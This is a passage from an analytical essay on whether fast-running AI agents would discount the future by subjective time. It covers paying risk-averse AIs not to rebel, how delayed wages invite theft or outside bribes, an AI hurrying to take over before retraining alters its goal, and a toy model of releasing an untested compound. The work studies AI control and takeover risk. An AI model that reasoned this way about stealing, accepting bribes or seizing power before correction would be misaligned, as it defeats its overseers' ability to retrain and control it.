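Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is more cautious about what a fast mind would want. Bostrom expects it to prefer digital objects, because the physical world would seem to move in slow motion. Such a mind could live in virtual reality and work in the information economy. Bostrom mentions tiny manipulators as an alternative, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. The natural frequency of a system tends to be inversely proportional to its length, so if an arm one meter long makes one movement per second, an arm one micrometer long could make about a million, roughly Drexler's figure.

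Fast minds could be dangerous even if they stay in virtual reality instead of building nanotechnology, because people would have few chances to check decisions the minds made among themselves. Bostrom suggests that fast minds might deal mainly with each other, and that those that interact often might move into computers in the same building to avoid delays. At a millionfold speed-up, a signal crossing the globe would take about as much subjective time as the same trip by jet takes for a person.

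Neither argument depends on the agent discounting the future. A patient agent would also want faster tools, because they would let it do more. Impatience affects how much the agent would risk to get them. Suppose a physical task takes 30 days with ordinary machinery, but the agent could spend 7 days building tools that do it in 0.3 days. The faster tools bring the result forward by 22.7 days. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, this makes the result more valuable by the following amounts.

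| Speed factor | Value with faster tools, compared with ordinary machinery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% higher |
| 100 | 20% higher |
| 1,000 | 6 times as high |
| 10,000 | 125 million times as high |

At human speed, the agent would hardly bother to build the tools, and even a 1% risk of ruining the project would deter it. At a speed factor of 10,000, it would build them despite a 99% risk of ruining the project, because the 1% chance of success would still be worth over a million times as much as the slow route.

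At a speed factor of a million, the effect disappears. A week is about 19,000 subjective years, and a discount rate of 3% per subjective year reduces the value of a result that far away to about 1 part in 10^250. An agent with that discount rate would never start on Yudkowsky's route, so the fast mind in his argument must be very patient in subjective time. The pressure to build faster tools is strongest at lower speeds, where the agent still cares about a result a week away but far more about one tomorrow.

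This limit applies only to tools that the agent must first build. If people had already built fast manipulators for their own purposes, even the fastest agent could use them immediately. With fast tools, the agent could also take over within the time it is willing to wait.

### Late payments and late punishments

People could also try to control an AI by paying it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before, and then paying them not to rebel. In the main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of

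1 − e^(−0.01 × w)

which never exceeds 1, however large its wealth. The AI expects a rebellion to succeed half the time and to leave it with nothing otherwise, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. It thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay the x dollars they promise. It therefore cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × x)) > 0.5

which is true once x reaches about $394. If the AI expected people to pay less than half the time, no offer would be enough.

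The $394 is a present value, so a steady wage could replace it. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a permanent wage worth $394 today pays about $39 a year, or 10.8 cents a day. If the 10% instead applies to each subjective year, an AI with a speed factor of 1,000 goes through a thousand such years in one wall-clock year, and the necessary wage rises a thousandfold, to about $108 a day.

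A delayed lump sum becomes far more expensive if a fast AI discounts by subjective time. The paper suggests paying for some work years later, once people can judge how good it was. It calculates that a payment five years away would have to be about $633 at human speed, which is the original sum multiplied by 1.1 for each year of delay. At 1,000 times human speed, the AI would experience those five years as 5,000, and the sum would have to be multiplied by 1.1 for each of them.

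| Speed factor | Wage per wall-clock day | Lump sum paid in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 cents | $633 |
| 10 | $1.08 | $46,000 |
| 100 | $10.80 | $2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | $108 | a 210-digit number of dollars |

The wage remains affordable. *Risk-Averse AIs* puts it at around 1.2 cents per million tokens for an AI that produces 100 tokens per second, or about 0.1% of what leading companies charge for their best models. If a faster AI produces proportionally more tokens, its wage per token stays the same. But it would have to be paid frequently, because at a speed factor of 1,000, a single payment 30 days away would have to be nearly $1 million to be worth $394 now.

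This undermines the proposal for AI safety research, where people might most want to use it. Bad safety research can look sound, and people may not find the flaws for years, so the paper suggests delaying payment. A fast AI that discounted by subjective time would ignore such an offer. The paper also suggests auditing part of the work, which helps only if the audit is quick, and having a second AI criticize the work in a debate, which could run at machine speed. Finally, it calls for people to vet how AIs spend their money. Vetting takes time too, and an impatient AI would place little value on money it couldn't spend yet.

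Late punishment fails in the same way. Suppose an AI with a speed factor of 1,000 earns $108 a day, and its employer needs 30 days to discover a theft and stop the wage. At the moment of the theft, all the income the AI would lose is worth about 16 cents to it. At human speed, the same income would be worth about $391.

The paper's petty theft example shows how delay can change the AI's choice. The AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the utility function above, it cooperates. But stealing becomes the better choice if the present value of the promised payment falls below about $20. For an AI that discounts at 10% per subjective year, this happens when the $394 is 31 subjective years away. That is 31 calendar years at human speed, but 11 days at a speed factor of 1,000.

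Outsiders could exploit an AI's impatience. The paper argues that risk-averse AIs would be hard to bribe, because they care more about an offer's credibility than its size and would trust their developers more than strangers. An AI that was also impatient would care how soon it was paid. If its developers were going to pay it $394 in 30 days, a stranger it trusted slightly less could outbid them by offering 20 cents immediately.

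Impatience also reduces the value of a rebellion that takes months to succeed, so late wages don't always make rebellion more attractive. Quick theft and quick bribes are the greater danger. The paper also suggests paying AIs to reveal that they are misaligned. This could work however fast the AI is, because people could pay almost immediately, provided that the AI could also spend the money quickly.

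### Hurrying to beat a deadline

An AI might also act early because it expects people to change or replace it. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI in training that understands its situation, earns high rewards on purpose and has a goal that means nothing to people. Such an AI might wait until it was sure it could take over, but the essay points out that waiting is also risky for the AI, because further training might alter its goal, and its developers might apply new alignment techniques or abandon it for a better model.

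The AI would therefore weigh the risk that its goal will be replaced ("goal decay") against the improvement in its chances of taking over. Suppose an attempt to take over has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 15% chance in six months, but training has a 50% chance of replacing the AI's goal by then. Waiting gives the AI only a 7.5% chance of taking over with its original goal, so it does better to act now.

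This reason for haste is an external deadline, so it would apply even to an AI with a discount rate of zero. Speed also affects deadlines and impatience differently. If developers plan to retrain an AI in 30 days, a speed factor of 1,000 gives it 82 subjective years to prepare. If the AI discounts by subjective time, the same speed factor makes it discount a reward 30 days away much more heavily.

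Fear of retraining and impatience also favor different actions. An AI that fears retraining needs to start before the deadline, but once it has made itself safe from retraining, it can wait a century for its paperclips. An impatient AI needs its paperclips soon, so it favors small, immediate gains and would reject as too slow some takeover attempts that fear of retraining can motivate. Developers could reduce the fear, but not the impatience, by credibly promising to preserve the AI and its goal.

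It is uncertain how strong the fear would be. An AI that already performs well in training might keep its goal, because nothing in training would push it to change. The essay's author doubts this, since nothing in particular would preserve the goal either, and training could change it by accident. The AI might also learn to manipulate its own training to protect its goal. If it could do that before it could attempt a takeover, it would no longer have to hurry because of training. Its company might still abandon the project, a risk the author guesses is smaller but harder for the AI to avoid. One reader thought a fixed goal was extremely unlikely, and so did not expect AIs to rebel to protect one.

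Readers also disagreed about how rationally such an AI would time a takeover attempt. One expected that some of the first AIs capable of a takeover would act too early and others would wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational. The first reader replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because training might not have selected for that skill. Another reader objected that a weak AI has better options than a risky takeover, since it could trade with people, seek legal rights or argue publicly for its values, and its arguments might outlast it. The author agreed that a takeover is much less attractive when it is unlikely to succeed.

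If an AI did attack early, its haste could help people. The author suggests that the first attempt might be "weaker and more defeasible" than people usually expect, because the AI might still be below human level at many tasks and have weaknesses like those of present language models. People could then use defenses that a more capable AI would foresee and counter. But the author asks what would prevent better attempts after people had defeated the first.

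This reply is strongest for an AI that has to overcome people's resistance, because poor preparation makes that AI easier to stop. It is much weaker for an AI that releases a compound without waiting for the test result. That AI doesn't have to defeat anyone, and it doesn't know whether the compound is poisonous because it didn't prepare.

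## The case that fast agents would not be impatient

The hope that impatience would prevent takeovers and the fear that it would cause accidents both assume that a fast mind discounts the future by subjective time. An online essay from 2011 describes how the world might seem to a fast mind. At a speed factor of a million, a distant website would take a subjective day or two to respond. At a speed factor of a billion, even an eight-hour wait for a new generation of computer hardware would last about a million subjective years.

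The essay concludes that fast minds would build smaller and faster computers instead of traveling to other stars, because the opportunity cost of travel (the value of whatever else they could have done with the same time and resources) would rise in proportion to their speed. Light from the nearest star beyond the Sun takes 4.2 years to arrive, which would be 4.2 million subjective years for a mind sped up a million times.

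After several readers objected, the author gave up part of the argument and denied having meant that subjective time sets the discount rate. The author added that higher speed slows the subjective return on better computer chips as much as on space travel. So speed alone does not change which of two physical projects is the better investment. It favors only work that speeds up along with the mind, such as mathematics or software.

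A preference for work with quick results can look like impatience. *Against discount rates* rejects discounting in an agent's pure preferences, but distinguishes it from a "pseudo-discount rate" that comes from inflation, better investments or the risk of catastrophe. For example, an agent that doesn't discount at all might have to choose between improving its software, which doubles its output every week, and running a six-month drug trial. It might put off the trial because better software would let it do more of everything later. But it would still care about a compound that poisons people in ten years, because having a good investment today doesn't make their deaths matter less to it.

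### Lifetimes, risks and outcomes

One reader proposed that an agent's natural discount rate depends on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict better than chance. Suppose a machine faces a constant 20% annual rate of permanent shutdown, and so expects to run for five more years, and it values only what happens while it is running. A result one year away keeps 82% of its value however fast the machine runs. For an agent with a speed factor of 1,000 and a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, the same result keeps about one part in 10 trillion of its value.

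This reply works if the agent's lifetime is fixed in wall-clock time, for example because its developers will replace it next year. Another reader noted that a faster mind then has more subjective years to live, which offsets the longer subjective waits. But if an agent must stop after a fixed number of steps, running faster makes it stop sooner. At a speed factor of 1,000, an agent with 100 subjective years to live has only about five weeks of wall-clock time. If it cares only about what happens in its lifetime, its wall-clock horizon shrinks as its speed increases.

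The world could also become harder to predict if many agents became fast together. A third reader gave the example of electronic markets, where prices change so quickly that information from a machine more than a few kilometers away is already out of date. In such a world, an agent might be unable to predict next month's prices, though it could still predict the position of a planet as well as before.

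Other readers thought the essay projected human feelings onto machines. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and that value doesn't have to depend on how long the agent waited. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist a century from now, a delay matters only if it reduces the final number. The agent could pause or do other work while it waited, and running it a thousand times faster would not change what it wants.

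That shows that a fast agent can be patient, not that it will be. The readers also argued that exceptions would matter more than the typical mind, because even if most fast minds stayed at home, those that expanded would gain more resources and eventually dominate. The same reasoning weakens the hope that impatience would prevent a takeover, since a single patient agent with enough power could carry out the long plan. Accidents would still be a danger in a world with both kinds of agents, because a single impatient agent could release the poison.

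Animals provide some evidence against the idea that discounting depends on expected lifetime. In *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024) note that how long animals will wait in experiments seems generally unrelated to how long they live. They suggest that impatience is a by-product of natural selection, and test this with a simulated population of 500 agents. The population can evolve toward a nearby reward or give it up for a more distant one. It reaches the distant reward only if that reward is much larger and not too far away, and any uncertainty about the reward makes success extremely unlikely.

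Animals may be impatient partly because evolution does not easily favor behavior whose benefits come late and unreliably. A machine that calculates the consequences of its actions need not have that limitation, although the process that trained it might.

### Impatience from poor foresight

An agent can also seem impatient when it cares about the future as much as the present but can't foresee it clearly. *Myopia and Discounting* models such an agent estimating the value u of an event t years away. The agent knows from past experience that the values of such events have mean m and variance V. It also imagines the event and arrives at an estimate x, which is correct on average but has a random error whose variance, W × t, is proportional to the delay.

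The agent should trust x less as the error grows, and rely more on the average. Its best estimate is

m + D(t) × (x − m)

where

D(t) = 1 / (1 + a × t) and a = W / V

If m is zero, such agents on average value the event at D(t) × u, so an observer who knows the true value u would think they were discounting the future. With a = 0.1 per year, an event keeps half its weight at a delay of 10 years, a quarter at 30 and a tenth at 90.

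The paper's example is a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. The driver would lose 2 units of utility by swerving now and 4 by hitting the pothole, but most potholes are small, and hitting one loses about 1. If the variance of the driver's error is nine times the variance among potholes, D is 0.1. The average driver then expects to lose 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 units by hitting the pothole, which is less than 2, and so doesn't swerve. A patient agent with poor foresight can therefore cause the same harm as an impatient one. However, the driver would gladly give something up for a better view of the road, while an agent that barely cared about the damage would not.

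If m isn't zero, distant events look average rather than worthless. Suppose events of some kind are worth 1 on average, but one of them will be worth −1. With a = 0.1, agents on average judge that event to be worth zero when it is 10 years away, and mildly good when it is further off. An agent used to good results could therefore mistake a distant disaster for something harmless.

In this model, thinking faster makes an agent act more patiently. If the agent imagines the event n times with independent errors and averages the results, the variance of the error falls to 1/n of its original value, and a falls in the same proportion. An agent with a speed factor of 1,000 can run a thousand times as many of these simulations in the same wall-clock time. If a was 0.1 per year, it falls to 0.0001, and the delay at which an event keeps half its weight rises from 10 years to 10,000. Discounting by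 subjective time has the opposite effect, because the same increase in speed cuts the wall-clock half-life of value to a thousandth.

But thinking can't supply every fact. Suppose half the error variance in a forecast of a drug's effects comes from things that only a clinical trial can reveal. The weight is then

1 / (1 + (0.05 + 0.05/n) × t)

The table gives the weight of an event 10 years away.

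| Number of simulations | Thinking can reduce all the error | Thinking can reduce half the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.67 |

In the right-hand column, almost all the improvement comes from the first ten simulations. If nothing but a trial could reduce the error, the weight would stay at 0.50 however fast the agent thought. The formula also holds only if the errors are independent. An agent that runs a thousand simulations from the same false assumption will repeat the same mistake in each one.

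*Myopia and Discounting* also has a version in which the value of an event depends on N equally important facts, and an agent that knows n of them gives the event a weight of n/N. The paper assumes for simplicity that enough effort can uncover every fact, but acknowledges that some may be impossible to know in advance. If four of the ten facts that determine a compound's safety require an experiment, thinking alone cannot raise the weight above 0.6.

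In one variant, working out n facts t periods ahead takes n × t steps of thought. With 10 facts and 100 steps, an agent can foresee all 10 facts up to 10 periods ahead, but only five of them 20 periods ahead. With a thousand times as many steps, it could foresee all 10 up to 10,000 periods ahead, if thinking could reveal them all.

A fast, patient agent would therefore seem less and less impatient in mathematics or programming, but might continue to seem impatient in medicine, where it depends on slow feedback. Even there, unlike an agent that discounts by subjective time, it would want to run a clinical trial because it cares about what the trial would reveal.

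Some evidence from people and animals fits this account. *Myopia and Discounting* cites an experiment in which people divided a task between the present and a later date. Those who had an hour to think beforehand chose more patiently than those who decided at once. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested four rhesus monkeys on two computer tasks. One was the standard choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, in which animals often seem to value a reward half as much after a delay of only a few seconds. In the other, the monkeys decided how long to keep feeding at a simulated food patch before moving on, and they were significantly more patient. If they had applied a single fixed discount rate, they would have been similarly patient in both tasks.

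*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* found that people who discounted more steeply also thought the chance of receiving a reward fell faster with delay. This is consistent with uncertainty causing the discounting, but a correlation can't show that it does.

### Perceived time in people

A rival explanation gives more support to the idea that fast minds would be impatient. People seem to compress long delays, so that two years feels less than twice as long as one. Suppose a delay of t years feels like ln(1 + c × t)/c years, where c sets the strength of the compression, and people discount felt time at a constant rate r. The weight of a reward is then

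(1 + c × t)^(−r/c)

When r equals c, this is 1/(1 + c × t), the same curve that poor foresight produces. The two explanations can therefore predict the same choices at human speed but opposite effects of thinking faster. Speed could make the agent less patient by making a wait feel longer, or make it seem more patient by improving its forecasts.

In the summer of 2011, economists tested the role of felt time with 178 volunteers at the London School of Economics. The volunteers marked how far away various dates felt, from the next day to 52 weeks later, on a line running from "very short" to "very long". The economists then converted each delay into felt days by dividing its mark's distance along the line by the same person's distance for one day.

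Each volunteer then made 108 choices between £100 sooner and a larger sum later, over the same delays. The extra money corresponded to annual interest rates of 5% to 80%. To make the choices matter, the economists picked one question at random and gave each volunteer a 5% chance of receiving the option they had chosen.

The volunteers' discount rates ranged from 57% to 110% a year when measured in calendar time, and fell sharply as the delay grew. In felt time, the rates were only about 12% to 25%, and those for delays between one week and one year did not differ significantly. The volunteers still showed extra impatience when one option was money that same day.

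These results suggest that people discount a delay according to how long it feels in advance, but they don't show that next year would feel further away to a faster thinker. The more relevant experiments measure people's internal clocks, or how quickly time seems to pass for them, and these experiments have produced conflicting results.

*Quantifying the contribution of individual variation in timing to delay-discounting* (Lukinova and Erlich, 2021) reports that some earlier studies had linked faster internal clocks to less patience, others had found no link, and at least one had found the opposite. Lukinova and Erlich asked 50 students to estimate and produce intervals of seconds to minutes, and found no significant correlation between the speed of a student's clock and how strongly the student discounted delayed rewards. Clock speed helped slightly to explain choices about short delays,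 but only among the 26 students who did the timing and choice tasks on the same day.

*Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* (George, Moll and colleagues, 2026) tested 226 people, some of whose choices involved waiting through delays of up to 16 seconds. Clock speed had no significant relationship with patience. The strongest correlation was 0.13, and it ran against the theory, since people with faster clocks were slightly more patient. By contrast, *Parahippocampal–ventromedial prefrontal cortex functional coupling mediates the association between subjective time perception and discounting* (Han and Jung, 2025) reported a link in a brain-imaging experiment that used moving scenery to alter people's sense of time. But people's clocks differ by far less than a factor of a thousand, so none of these experiments can rule out an effect at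 such speeds.

People also adjust their impatience to the delays they face. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, had 63 students choose between a few coins immediately and more coins later. The delay lasted days in one task and seconds in others, where the students had to sit through it. Their discount rates per second in the short tasks were similar to their rates per day in the long one, even though a day has 86,400 seconds. So people don't seem to apply one fixed rate to every second of waiting, although the most impatient students in one task also tended to be the most impatient in the others. A human-like mind running a thousand times faster might likewise adjust its impatience to the usual length of its projects.

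Language models learn from human writing and could pick up human ways of representing time. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 were. Larger models tended to rate years as more alike the further they lay from a point near the present, which resembles the compression found in people. But the models compared dates rather than choosing between rewards, so the result is only weak evidence about patience. The compression was also measured in calendar years, which don't get longer for a model when it runs on faster hardware.

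### Whether capable planners care about the long term

Some people expect capable agents to be patient regardless of how they perceive time. In an online exchange about short-sighted AI, one participant argued that long-term thinking is convergent, meaning that many ways of building a capable agent would produce it. A short-sighted agent has to understand rocks just as a far-sighted one does, and the participant expected the skills for making things happen to carry over from short projects to long ones.

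The participant added that nobody knows how to separate thinking about distant effects from caring about them. If people searched for programs that think about the long term, the first thousand they found would also care about it. A short-sighted agent would be possible but "very unnatural". On this view, short-sightedness isn't an easy way to stop an agent from seeking power, because making an agent truly short-sighted is at least as hard as removing its reasons to seek power.

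Another participant replied with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. An agent could always prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. It could understand the next century and still not care about it.

The first participant accepted that such an agent could exist, but denied that designers could get one simply by choosing what to reward in training. The orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this, because it concerns which agents are possible, not which ones training would produce. But the claim about the first thousand programs is also a guess, since nobody has done the search. Chess programs plan many moves ahead without trying to influence the next game, so a program can plan without having unlimited concern for the future. They model only the board, though, and more general agents might be different.

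The argument for convergence is especially strong for fast agents. At a speed factor of a million, 17 minutes of wall-clock time is decades of subjective time, so even an agent with a 17-minute horizon would need to gather resources, put off rewards and finish projects that felt decades long. It might apply the same habits to a project that took a wall-clock month, but they might not carry over, because a month would be about 83,000 subjective years, far longer than anything it was used to.

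A third participant thought a rational agent's discount rate should match facts about the world, such as how fast paperclips decay or the interest rate on investments. If paperclips rust away at 1% a year, an agent that wants many of them a century from now has a reason to make them later rather than sooner. Thinking faster doesn't change how fast paperclips rust, so this reasoning doesn't support discounting by subjective time.

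### When a fast agent would discount by subjective time

Discounting by subjective time is most plausible for a mind copied from a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular people. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, and even the longer-lasting ones would stay useful for perhaps a subjective century. That is about five weeks of wall-clock time.

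On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that the em economy would double roughly every month, which at that speed is about 83 subjective years. If an em kept a human discount rate of 3% per subjective year, the two dollars it would get from investing one dollar for a month would be worth only 16 cents to it today, so it would rather spend the dollar. If it adjusted its patience to the length of its usual projects, as the students did with seconds and days, it might invest.

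Designers could also cause this kind of impatience without copying a human mind, by training an agent with a fixed discount per step instead of per second. Developers of language models often use no discount at all. But if an agent did learn to discount rewards per step, moving it to faster hardware would shorten its wall-clock horizon, even though nobody had changed its goals.

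## Whether impatience favours waiting, acting at once or doing nothing

Even if a fast agent discounts by subjective time, its impatience could make it either more or less cautious. An impatient agent is reluctant to wait for a test, but it also cares less about what it would gain by acting, so it may not act at all. In an invented example, the same agent is careful, reckless or idle depending on how fast it runs.

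### A one-day test before an irreversible step

Suppose an agent has made a new compound and could release it. There is a 90% chance that the compound is useful, in which case the agent gains 1 unit of value by releasing it. There is a 10% chance that the compound is poisonous, in which case the agent loses 5 units by releasing it, because this agent cares about people. Nobody can undo the release, and the gain or loss comes a day later. A one-day test would show whether the compound is poisonous. The agent loses 0.05 units now by preparing everything, whether or not it tests first.

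Let y be the weight the agent gives to a result one day away, which is e^(−0.03 × s/365) at a discount rate of 3% per subjective year. An untested release gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so acting at once is worth

0.4 × y − 0.05

An agent that tests first releases only a useful compound, but its gain comes after two days. Testing is worth

0.9 × y^2 − 0.05

Doing nothing is worth zero. The agent tests the compound if y is above 0.444 (0.4/0.9), releases it untested if y is between 0.125 (0.05/0.4) and 0.444, and does nothing if y is below 0.125. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, the agent switches from testing to untested release at a speed factor of about 9,900, and from untested release to doing nothing at about 25,300.

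| Speed factor | y | Acting at once | Testing first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.35 | 0.85 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.71 | Test |
| 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.35 | Test |
| 15,000 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Act at once |
| 30,000 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.04 | Do nothing |

This agent has a 10% chance of poisoning people at 15,000 times human speed, but no chance at 5,000 or 30,000 times. Halving the speed of the fastest agent to make it safer would therefore introduce that 10% chance.

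The first change follows from a rule that *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives for decisions about delay in biology, economics and machine learning: an agent should wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and act when the two are equal. Here a day's wait raises the average value of a release from 0.4 to 0.9, a continuous growth rate of 81% a day. The agent's discount rate reaches that level at a speed factor of about 9,900.

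The second change depends on the cost of preparation, which the agent incurs before it gets any benefit. If preparation cost 0.001 instead of 0.05, the agent would keep releasing untested compounds up to a speed factor of about 73,000. If it cost nothing, no amount of impatience would stop the agent, since even a tiny gain is better than none. Impatience can therefore keep an agent idle only if harmful actions have an upfront cost to the agent, a condition the hundred half-lives bound also required.

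### When the gain and the harm come at different times

Suppose instead that the gain comes at release and the harm a day later, as it might if customers paid on delivery and fell ill the next day. Acting at once is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 × y − 0.05, and testing first is worth 0.9 × y − 0.05. The agent skips the test if y is below 0.9/1.4, or 0.643, which happens above a speed factor of about 5,400. Beyond that point, no amount of further impatience stops it from releasing untested. As y approaches zero, the agent gives almost no weight to the harm, and the value of acting at once approaches 0.85, more than twice what an untested release is worth to a patient agent.

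In the opposite case, the harm comes at the moment of release and the gain comes a day later. Acting at once is then worth 0.9 × y − 0.5 − 0.05. For every possible y, this is less than the value of testing. The agent never releases the compound untested, because impatience shrinks the gain but not the harm.

| Timing | Tests first | Releases untested | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and harm both a day later | Up to 9,900 | 9,900 to 25,300 | Above 25,300 |
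| Gain at once, harm a day later | Up to 5,400 | Above 5,400 | Never |
| Harm at once, gain a day later | Up to 17,600 | Never | Above 17,600 |

The last row supports the hope that impatience would make agents safer, because it resembles a takeover, in which the agent spends effort and risks discovery early for a prize that comes late. The middle row supports the fear that impatience would cause accidents, and much ordinary work resembles it. For example, a programming agent may get its reward when it hands in code, while a fault in the code causes trouble the following week. People who deny that fast agents would be impatient can point out that an agent with a discount rate of 3% per *calendar* year gives tomorrow's result a weight of 0.9999 at any speed, so it tests first in every row.

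The size of the harm matters much more in some rows than others. If both results come a day later and the agent would lose 7 instead of 5 from the poison, an untested release gains only 0.2 on average and is never the agent's first choice. If the gain comes at once, a larger loss only raises the speed factor at which untested releases start. With a loss of 1,000, the agent tests up to a speed factor of about 35,000, does nothing from there to about 58,000, and releases the compound untested above that. With a loss of 8 billion, one for each person alive, untested releases start at about 250,000.

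All this assumes that the agent counts a poisoning as a loss, because patience makes an agent careful only about things it already values. An agent indifferent to people gains 1 from either kind of compound and learns nothing useful from the test, so it would have no reason to wait even if it were perfectly patient.

### The value of waiting in economics

Economists worked out much of this for environmental decisions, where mistakes can be permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, and that an efficient policy would then generally restrict the activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain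 quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

A planner who used averages for the compound would expect a gain of 0.4 whether it was released today or tomorrow, and so would see no reason to wait. But the planner might learn tomorrow that the compound is poisonous and keep it in the laboratory. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains how Arrow and Fisher's concept of quasi-option value corrects this error. It measures how much more waiting is worth to somebody who will learn something than to somebody who will not. For the compound it is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 before discounting, which is a 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 5.

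This quantity is never negative, but the overall benefit of waiting can be, and Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly because another economist had confused the two. For the agent with a speed factor of 15,000, a day's delay lowers the value of an untested release by 0.08, and the information from the test adds back only 0.04, so the information is worth something to the agent but not enough to justify the wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, likewise states that companies should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information is worth.

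An irreversible action isn't always a mistake, as Arrow and Fisher noted. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the decision-maker's ignorance. If the test gave the same result for useful and poisonous compounds, even a patient agent would release the compound at once, because doing so still gains 0.4 on average.

The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and benefits that grow in proportion to the size of the project. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the prospect of learning also makes decision-makers keep their options open in most other cases, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. But these comparisons vary only how much the decision-maker can learn. To find the effect of impatience, an economist has to vary the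 discount rate instead and hold learning fixed.

### Interest rates and irreversible investment

Chetty (2007), in *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment*, studies companies that must decide whether to build now or learn more first. Chetty finds that when interest rates are low, raising them increases investment, because it makes waiting for information more expensive. Once rates are high enough, raising them further reduces investment, as is usually expected, because future revenue is then worth less compared with today's costs.

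The working-paper version, *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty, 2004), gives an example in which a factory costs 100 and returns 140 if demand is strong and 80 if it is weak. Suppose a company is 95% sure of strong demand and would know for certain after waiting one period. (Chetty's companies get a less reliable signal.) The company builds immediately only if the interest rate is between about 3.5% and 28.5% per period. Below 3.5%, a period's delay costs so little that the company waits to be sure. Above 28.5%, it prefers to put off spending the 100, and above 40% it wouldn't build even if it knew demand was strong.

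This resembles the agent that tests, then acts at once, then does nothing as its speed factor rises. But a company that waits doesn't pay for the factory until it builds, while the agent had to prepare before the test. If the agent could delay preparing until it had the test result, it would release the compound untested only between speed factors of about 13,800 and 21,400. Above that, it would go back to testing, mainly to postpone the loss of 0.05 from preparing, and above about 36,400 it would do nothing. The range in which impatience is dangerous thus depends on a detail as small as when the agent has to prepare.

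A more important difference is that the company can lose no more than it spends on the factory, and it spends that money before any revenue arrives, so a high enough interest rate always stops it. There is no such protection against an agent whose actions harm people later. In the case with an immediate gain, the graph therefore rises and never comes down.

Chetty also reviews evidence that interest rates affect when companies act. Moel and Tufano studied gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997 and found that owners were more likely to keep them open when interest rates were high. Closing a mine costs money immediately and saves money later, so impatience favored doing nothing. Hellman and Puri studied start-ups in Silicon Valley and found that those with venture capital, an expensive form of funding, brought their products to market much faster than other start-ups. In this case impatience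 favored haste, though venture capitalists may also hurry companies in other ways. Hellman and Puri tried to rule out the possibility that venture capitalists simply chose faster companies.

The two studies show that both effects occur among people, but at interest rates that an agent with a speed factor of 10,000 would hardly notice. They can't show which effect would be stronger at an interest rate of 81% a day.

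### How sure the agent is

When the interest rate is zero, every company in Chetty's basic model prefers to wait or is indifferent. As the rate rises, the companies most confident of success stop waiting first. Less confident ones follow, and because more of their projects fail, the average profit on new investments falls until total investment reaches its peak.

Confidence has a similar effect on the agent with the compound. The following table uses the original example, in which the gain and the harm both come a day after release and preparation uses the agent's resources now.

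| Agent's confidence that the compound is useful | Stops testing above | Does nothing above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,900 | 25,300 |
| 95% | 3,700 | 32,100 |
| 99% | 630 | 35,700 |
| 99.9% | 61 | 36,400 |

An agent that is only 85% sure never releases the compound untested. It tests the compound at speed factors up to about 17,200 and does nothing at higher ones.

If the agents' confidence is justified, the early releases are also the safest, since only one compound in a thousand is poisonous in the last row. Overconfidence is more worrying. An agent that is 99% sure a compound is safe, when the true probability is 90%, stops testing at a speed factor of 630 instead of 9,900, and one in ten of its compounds is poisonous. It also skips the test that would have shown it was overconfident.

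Competition can make even a perfectly patient agent hurry. Chetty notes that if rivals will take some of the profits, the most confident companies invest immediately even at an interest rate of zero. Similarly, an agent with a discount rate of zero would skip the test if there were more than a 56% chance that somebody else would release the compound during it and leave the agent with nothing. Unlike an impatient agent, it would never become idle, because it fully values the gain that acting brings tomorrow.

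### Shorter tests

People can also reduce the danger by making the test faster. If the test takes d days, the agent skips it above a speed factor of 9,900/d, but the speed at which it gives up on untested releases stays at 25,300. With a test shorter than about 0.39 days, or nine hours and twenty minutes, the agent would do nothing before it became impatient enough to skip the test. Designers could rely on this without knowing the agent's speed or discount rate, because only the length of the test relative to the day's wait for the result matters. (Pausing the agent's thinking during the test could have the same effect.)

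Shortening the test helps less if the gain is immediate. With a one-hour test, the agent starts skipping the test at a speed factor of about 23,800 instead of 5,400, but an agent faster than that still releases the compound untested.

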